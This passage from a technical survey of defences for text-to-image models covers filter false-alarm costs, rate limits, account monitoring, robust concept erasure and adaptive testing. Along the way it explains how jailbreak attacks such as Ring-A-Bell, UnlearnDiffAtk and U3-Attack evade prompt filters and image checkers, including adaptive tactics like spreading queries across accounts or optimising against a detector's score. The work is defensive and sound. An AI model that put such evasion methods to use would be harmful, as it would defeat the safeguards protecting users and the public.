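| Language model that judges intent | Disguised requests for harmful writing | 64% | 2% |
| GuardPaint's auditor | Labelled pictures | 78% of nudity, 89% of violence | About 3% |
| CSTI | Mainly token-level attacks and openly unsafe prompts | 92.4% | 5% (8.25% of look-alikes) |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Images harmful only in combination | 16.4% | 3.5% |
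| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Images harmful only in combination | 71.4% | 9.8% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the checks. Only the first row gives both rates for a filter tested on disguised prompts, and the harmless prompts in that test were easy to recognise.

Harmless look-alikes are a more demanding test for a defence against semantic attacks, because the defence has to distinguish a forbidden subject from something that looks similar. *AEGIS* (2026), a defence against visual synonyms, tests this with skin-coloured clothing and red liquids. Several competing defences removed or distorted these details. The test had only five prompts each for nudity and violence, too few to give a useful false-alarm rate.

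*InGuard* (2026) used harmless prompts close to the boundary more systematically. It grades the prompt's embeddings, alters the risky ones, and checks an estimate of the finished picture during generation. On five open models, it reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% and disturbed harmless prompts 57.5% to 73.5% less than a guardrail outside the image model. Those reductions are relative, so if the outside guardrail disturbed 10% of harmless prompts, InGuard would disturb 2.7% to 4.3%.

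### The cost of false alarms

Even a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate can flag many harmless prompts, because nearly all of a large service's prompts are harmless. Suppose a hypothetical service receives a million prompts, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. The filter would correctly flag 950 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
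|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Refused | 950 | 9,990 |
| Accepted | 50 | 989,010 |

More than nine in ten refusals are mistakes. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in the CSTI comparison, the service would wrongly refuse 49,950 prompts. It would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1% to make no more wrong refusals than correct ones.

Published tests are too small to show whether a filter meets that standard. CSTI's main test used 300 harmless prompts. Even with no false alarms in 300 prompts, the Wilson upper limit on the true false-alarm rate would be almost 1.3%. A tester would need about 3,800 harmless prompts with no false alarms to lower that limit to 0.1%.

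The mistakes also affect some users more than others. Someone who makes landscapes may never see a refusal, while a nurse who illustrates wound care may see them every day. *Keep It CALM* (2026) argues that developers should judge a safeguard partly by how selectively it preserves permitted content, including medical, educational, artistic and historical pictures. A filter can score well on average over ordinary prompts and still make the image generator nearly useless to people who need one of these kinds of picture.

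A service could respond to a suspicious prompt by generating the picture and examining it more carefully before deciding whether to refuse. This takes more computing time, but a false alarm then causes a delay rather than a refusal.

### Making components harder to reuse

If a service can recognise the component that a universal attack reuses, each use increases the attacker's risk of discovery.

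Trigger strings should be the easiest to recognise. Two users are very unlikely to type the same meaningless sequence by chance, so a service could look for improbable strings that recur across accounts. Repetition alone isn't enough evidence of an attack, because many users add the same popular phrases about style or picture quality. For image patches, the service could look for the same pattern in different uploads, but it would need to allow for resizing and compression, which change the pixels.

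There appear to be no published measurements of how well this works on a text-to-image service. It can't catch a component that never reaches the service, such as Ring-A-Bell's concept vector or UPAM's rewriter.

If an image checker is private, an attacker can't use its gradients to train a patch. U3-Attack's shared patch did far worse against the two checkers it wasn't made for. If a service required all three checkers to approve a picture, the patch would succeed at most 36.1% of the time, its rate against Q16. If the service instead chose one checker at random each time, the patch's success rate would average about 63%, and the attacker could try again in the hope of getting the weakest checker.

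When several checkers run at once, each adds false alarms, and an attacker with copies of all three could train one patch against them together. Choosing a checker at random is more useful for making the service's answers harder to learn from.

Retraining the checker on known attacks is worthwhile when attackers reuse the same component, such as an adversarial patch or trigger. Once a developer has a working example, adding images or prompts that contain it to the training data should make it much less useful. The developer has to repeat the process if the attacker prepares a new one. Retraining is less reliable against new wording, because an attacker can describe the same scene in many ways that the training examples don't cover.

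### Limiting what an attacker learns from queries

Against attacks that learn from its responses, a service can allow fewer attempts, reveal less about each one, or notice the pattern.

A **rate limit** has to be strict to have much effect. Even a limit of five attempts per request would have stopped OptJail on little more than a third of prompts. To enforce that limit, the service would also have to recognise differently worded prompts as the same request. Comparing the pictures, including the withheld ones, could help because a semantic attack changes the wording but aims for the same scene. A limit on the whole account is simpler, but it also affects artists who legitimately try dozens of versions.

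An **uninformative refusal** gives the same message whether the prompt filter or the image checker caused it. OptJail did much better when it had the filter's response, so withholding the reason may help. The attacker can still tell from any refusal that the prompt failed.

Timing can also reveal why a request was refused. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CSTI stops a suspicious request after 8.2 seconds, while a full picture takes 21.2 seconds. A user could therefore tell an early stop from a late one even if the refusal messages were identical. The service could delay its early refusals, which would hide the difference without using more computing power. Hiding the cause would also leave honest users with less idea of what to change.

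**Account monitoring** uses patterns across a user's prompts, such as repeated refusals, that no single prompt reveals. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 1% of an ordinary user's prompts, independently of one another. That user has about a 1.4% chance of three or more refusals in 50 prompts. An attacker who is refused half the time has a 95% chance of reaching three within ten prompts.

But the nurse who illustrates wound care might be refused 20% of the time and would almost certainly reach three refusals in 50 prompts. Three refusals should therefore lead to a closer review, not an automatic suspension. This review can be much more accurate than the original filter. If half of 1,000 prompts from flagged accounts were harmful, the filter in the million-prompt example would correctly refuse 475 and wrongly refuse five.

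These three measures seem to have no published tests against text-to-image attacks, so we have to infer their value from how the attacks work. They do little against prompts prepared outside the image service. The perception-guided attack needs no queries to the service, and an attacker can develop metaphors on an open model before sending the finished prompts. Monitoring is also weaker when attackers use stolen accounts, as in the Storm-2139 case, because they can switch to another account.

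### Erasure trained against attack

Ordinary concept erasure trains the model mainly on the concept's name, so other inputs can still produce the concept. More robust methods search for those inputs during training and teach the model not to produce the concept from them either.

One such method, introduced in *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), is unrelated to the defence of the same name against visual synonyms. Its developers first examined what the older method ESD had changed when it erased nudity. The noise estimates for the concept's name and one close synonym had moved well away from their original values, but those for three other related words had barely changed, so an attacker could still use that part of the concept.

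AEGIS repeats three steps:

1. It searches for a vector a that makes the altered model's noise estimate as close as possible to the original model's estimate for the forbidden concept. This is an attack on the current version of the model.

2. It searches for a second vector t that represents the centre of the concept, beyond the one word used to name it. The original model's estimate for t has to be close to two things: its own estimate for the concept's name and the altered model's estimate for that name.

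3. It trains the altered model to respond to the attack vector a by moving away from t.

With z for the noisy picture, the third step minimises

‖ new(z, a) − [original(z) − η × (original(z, t) − original(z))] ‖²

The term original(z) is the estimate without a prompt. The difference original(z, t) − original(z) is the direction in which t pushes the picture, and the minus sign before η reverses it. A larger η strengthens the erasure.

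AEGIS also pulls the weights towards their original values so that the model can still draw everything else. It scales this pull according to how strongly it conflicts with the erasure, and leaves it out when there is no conflict. AEGIS doesn't need a separate collection of pictures to preserve the model's ability to draw other subjects.

Li and colleagues tested the new target t by adding it to older methods. With ESD alone, nudity appeared for 20.4% of prompts before the UnlearnDiffAtk attack and 76.1% after it. Adding the target lowered these rates to 6.4% and 26.1%. For AdvUnlearn, which already trained against attacks, the target lowered the rate from 15.5% to 1.4% before the attack and from 64.8% to 5.6% after it.

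Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, developed S-GRACE, which changes the text encoder instead of the denoising network. It also alternates between attack and repair. The attack searches for vectors that make the current model draw the concept, and an extra term keeps each vector's meaning close to that concept:

minimise ‖noise − model(z, a)‖² + λ × [1 − cos(E(concept), E(a))]

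The extra term matters because the search uses only one noisy picture, which keeps it fast but gives it little information. Without the term, UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded on 73.9% of prompts after erasure, compared with 12.7% with it.

To repair the encoder, S-GRACE trains it to turn the attack vectors away from the concept's original embedding while keeping them fairly close to their own previous embeddings. It also keeps the embeddings of related but harmless prompts unchanged. The whole process takes four minutes per concept.

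The table gives the nudity results from both papers. P4D is short for Prompting4Debugging. A lower FID means more realistic ordinary pictures.

| Paper and model | Before attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS paper: Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.7 |
| AEGIS paper: ESD | – | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 18.2 |
| AEGIS paper: SalUn | – | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 33.6 |
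| AEGIS paper: AEGIS | – | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.4 |
| S-GRACE paper: Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 92.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14.1 |
| S-GRACE paper: ESD | 14.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 26.1% | 14.4 |
| S-GRACE paper: S-GRACE | 2.1% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 5.6% | 15.0 |

Both methods greatly reduced the success of all three attacks and raised FID only modestly. SalUn, an older method, came close to AEGIS on robustness, but its FID was double the original model's.

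AEGIS's slightly lower attack success rates don't show that it is better than S-GRACE, because the two papers' results differ even for older methods. Ring-A-Bell's success rate against ESD was 69.7% in one and 26.1% in the other, and UnlearnDiffAtk's against AdvUnlearn was 64.8% and 21.1%. The AdvUnlearn difference may arise because Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network, although AdvUnlearn can also alter the text encoder.

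S-GRACE was much less effective on broader concepts. The share of prompts that produced violent images rose from 6.9% without an attack to 37.6% under UnlearnDiffAtk. For illegal activity, it rose from 12.2% to 73.5%, almost twice the unaltered model's rate with plain prompts. Illegal activity covers scenes with little in common, unlike nudity, which looks fairly consistent. Q16 was the judge for both categories, and its errors may affect these figures.

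Training against text attacks also may not protect a model from other kinds of attack. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to CCE, an attack that uses learned vectors. Anyone with the model's weights can still retrain it to draw the erased concept.

### What robust erasure does to other pictures

FID alone doesn't always show damage to a model. S-GRACE also lowered a score for how well pictures match their captions, from 31.34 to 29.44. In one experiment, Yin and colleagues removed the part of the training that protects other prompts. Attack success fell to zero because the model could hardly draw anything, including nudity. The caption score dropped to 16.70 and FID rose to 87.27.

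Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* that a method can score well on ordinary captions but still damage subjects close to the erased one. After erasing Barack Obama, a model may draw buses and kitchens well but Will Smith badly. The researchers therefore test 50 other celebrities as well as general captions.

Their own method limits this damage by preserving part of the erased subject's similarity to a more general subject. Suppose "nurse" starts with a similarity of 0.9 to "professional", and "street performer" starts with 0.4. If each must keep 80% of its original similarity, the minimums are 0.72 and 0.32. A fixed minimum of 0.72 for both would require "street performer" to become more similar to "professional" than it was at the start.

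For nudity, Chatthee and colleagues report only the general test, because no standard set of comparable harmless subjects exists. The published results therefore give little evidence of how robust erasure affects swimwear, classical statues or medical drawings, the pictures a developer should worry about most.

A method that leaves the weights alone avoids permanent damage. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, estimate how strongly a prompt's embedding e contains the unwanted concept, then subtract that amount:

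e′ = e − ρ × c

The vector c is the direction of the concept, and ρ is close to 0 when the concept seems absent and close to 1 when it seems present. This is almost the reverse of Ring-A-Bell, an attack that adds a concept vector to a prompt. A harmless prompt should stay nearly unchanged.

The method's weak point is its estimate of ρ, because it will subtract almost nothing if a metaphor's embedding has little in common with c. Xiong and colleagues include an optional detector that checks whether the concept has reappeared in the picture. If it has, the system applies a stronger subtraction and generates the picture again.

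### Why layers can fail together

Services combine these defences, but this helps less when the defences miss the same prompts. Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, and each of two filters misses 5% of them. If the filters' mistakes are independent, both will miss only two or three harmful prompts. If they miss the same prompts, all 50 get through and the second filter adds only false alarms. If each filter wrongly refuses 1% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, together they could refuse almost 20,000.

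T2I-RiskyPrompt, by Zhang and colleagues, provides data for comparing filters. Without a filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a bloody picture for 67.6% of the prompts that asked for one. The table shows the percentage with each filter.

| Filter | Prompts that still produced a bloody picture |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | 11.6% |
| Text classifier | 26.1% |
| Image classifier | 67.0% |
| Q16 | 18.0% |
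| All four, if their mistakes were independent | 1.2% |
| All four, as measured | 11.2% |

The three extra filters reduced the rate by only 0.4 percentage points beyond the keyword list alone. Nobody had altered these prompts to evade the filters. Some may have had mild wording and produced mild images, which would make them hard for any filter to catch. An attacker can search for such prompts deliberately. In *Transstratal Adversarial Attack*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that an attack can get past prompt filters, erased models and image filters together by exploiting their overlapping weaknesses.

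Layers with different weaknesses work better together. For theft, the best single filter in the same test left 5.3% and all four together left 0.8%. A keyword list and a text classifier also complement each other to some extent, because the list often misses gibberish and the classifier often misses metaphors. Combining two language models with similar training may help less, even if different companies made them. A developer can measure how well layers work together by counting the harmful prompts that get past all of them, instead of multiplying the layers' separate error rates.

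### Attacking the defence again

An old attack prompt may fail against a new defence only because it wasn't designed to beat that defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack to get past it.

Testing an erased model only with prompts prepared without using it can make the erasure look complete when it isn't. When Yin and colleagues compared CPE and other methods with S-GRACE, Ring-A-Bell, which prepares its prompts without using the erased model, never succeeded against CPE. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, which search for prompts that work on the erased model itself, succeeded 37.3% and 30.3% of the time.

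The right adjustment depends on the defence:

| Defence | What the adaptive attacker changes |
|---|---|
| Prompt filter based on a language model | Uses a similar model to screen candidate prompts |
| Detector inside the image model, such as CSTI | Lowers the detector's score as part of the search |
| Private image checker | Prepares the attack on several public checkers |
| Robust erasure | Looks for routes that the training left out, such as learned vectors |
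| Rate limits and account monitoring | Prepares elsewhere or spreads queries across accounts |

CSTI is a good candidate for such a test. If the attacker knows w and b, the score is easy to include in a gradient search:

minimise attack loss + λ × score

A high λ favours prompts that the detector classifies as safe, while a low one favours prompts that produce the forbidden picture. Testers should try several values, because an attack's failure at one value doesn't show that the defence is strong. The attacker may find no prompt that both passes the detector and produces the picture, which would be much better evidence for CSTI than its results on old prompts.

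The tester should give the attacker one set of requests for developing the attack and use another for the final score. The defence's thresholds must stay fixed throughout, including when the tester measures false alarms. Otherwise a developer could report robustness at a strict setting and few false alarms at a lenient one. Running the test twice is also useful, first with an attacker who has full knowledge of the defence and then with one who knows only what a real user would know. If only the first attacker succeeds, much of the protection comes from secrecy and would be lost in a leak.

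After the developer fixes a weakness, the tester should build a new attack as well as replaying the prompts that worked before. Replaying them checks that the fix works on those prompts, but a slightly different attack may still succeed.

Even without a full adaptive test, uneven results can suggest that a defence has learned to detect particular attacks instead of the underlying harm. In CSTI's tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GuardT2I caught 85.2% of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts but only 25.4% of its violence prompts. A large drop in detection on a new subject, a new attack or simple rewording is a warning sign. A high false-alarm rate on harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones is another, because it suggests the defence has learned superficial features.

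The overlap between training and testing can be harder to spot. AEGIS trains against vectors that make the altered model imitate the original model's response to the forbidden concept. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D search for much the same thing, so AEGIS's good results against them are partly results against the kind of attack it was trained to resist. Neither AEGIS nor S-GRACE was tested against the perception-guided or metaphor attacks. To find out whether a defence generalises, a developer should leave at least one whole family of attacks out of its training and tuning, then test the defence against that family.
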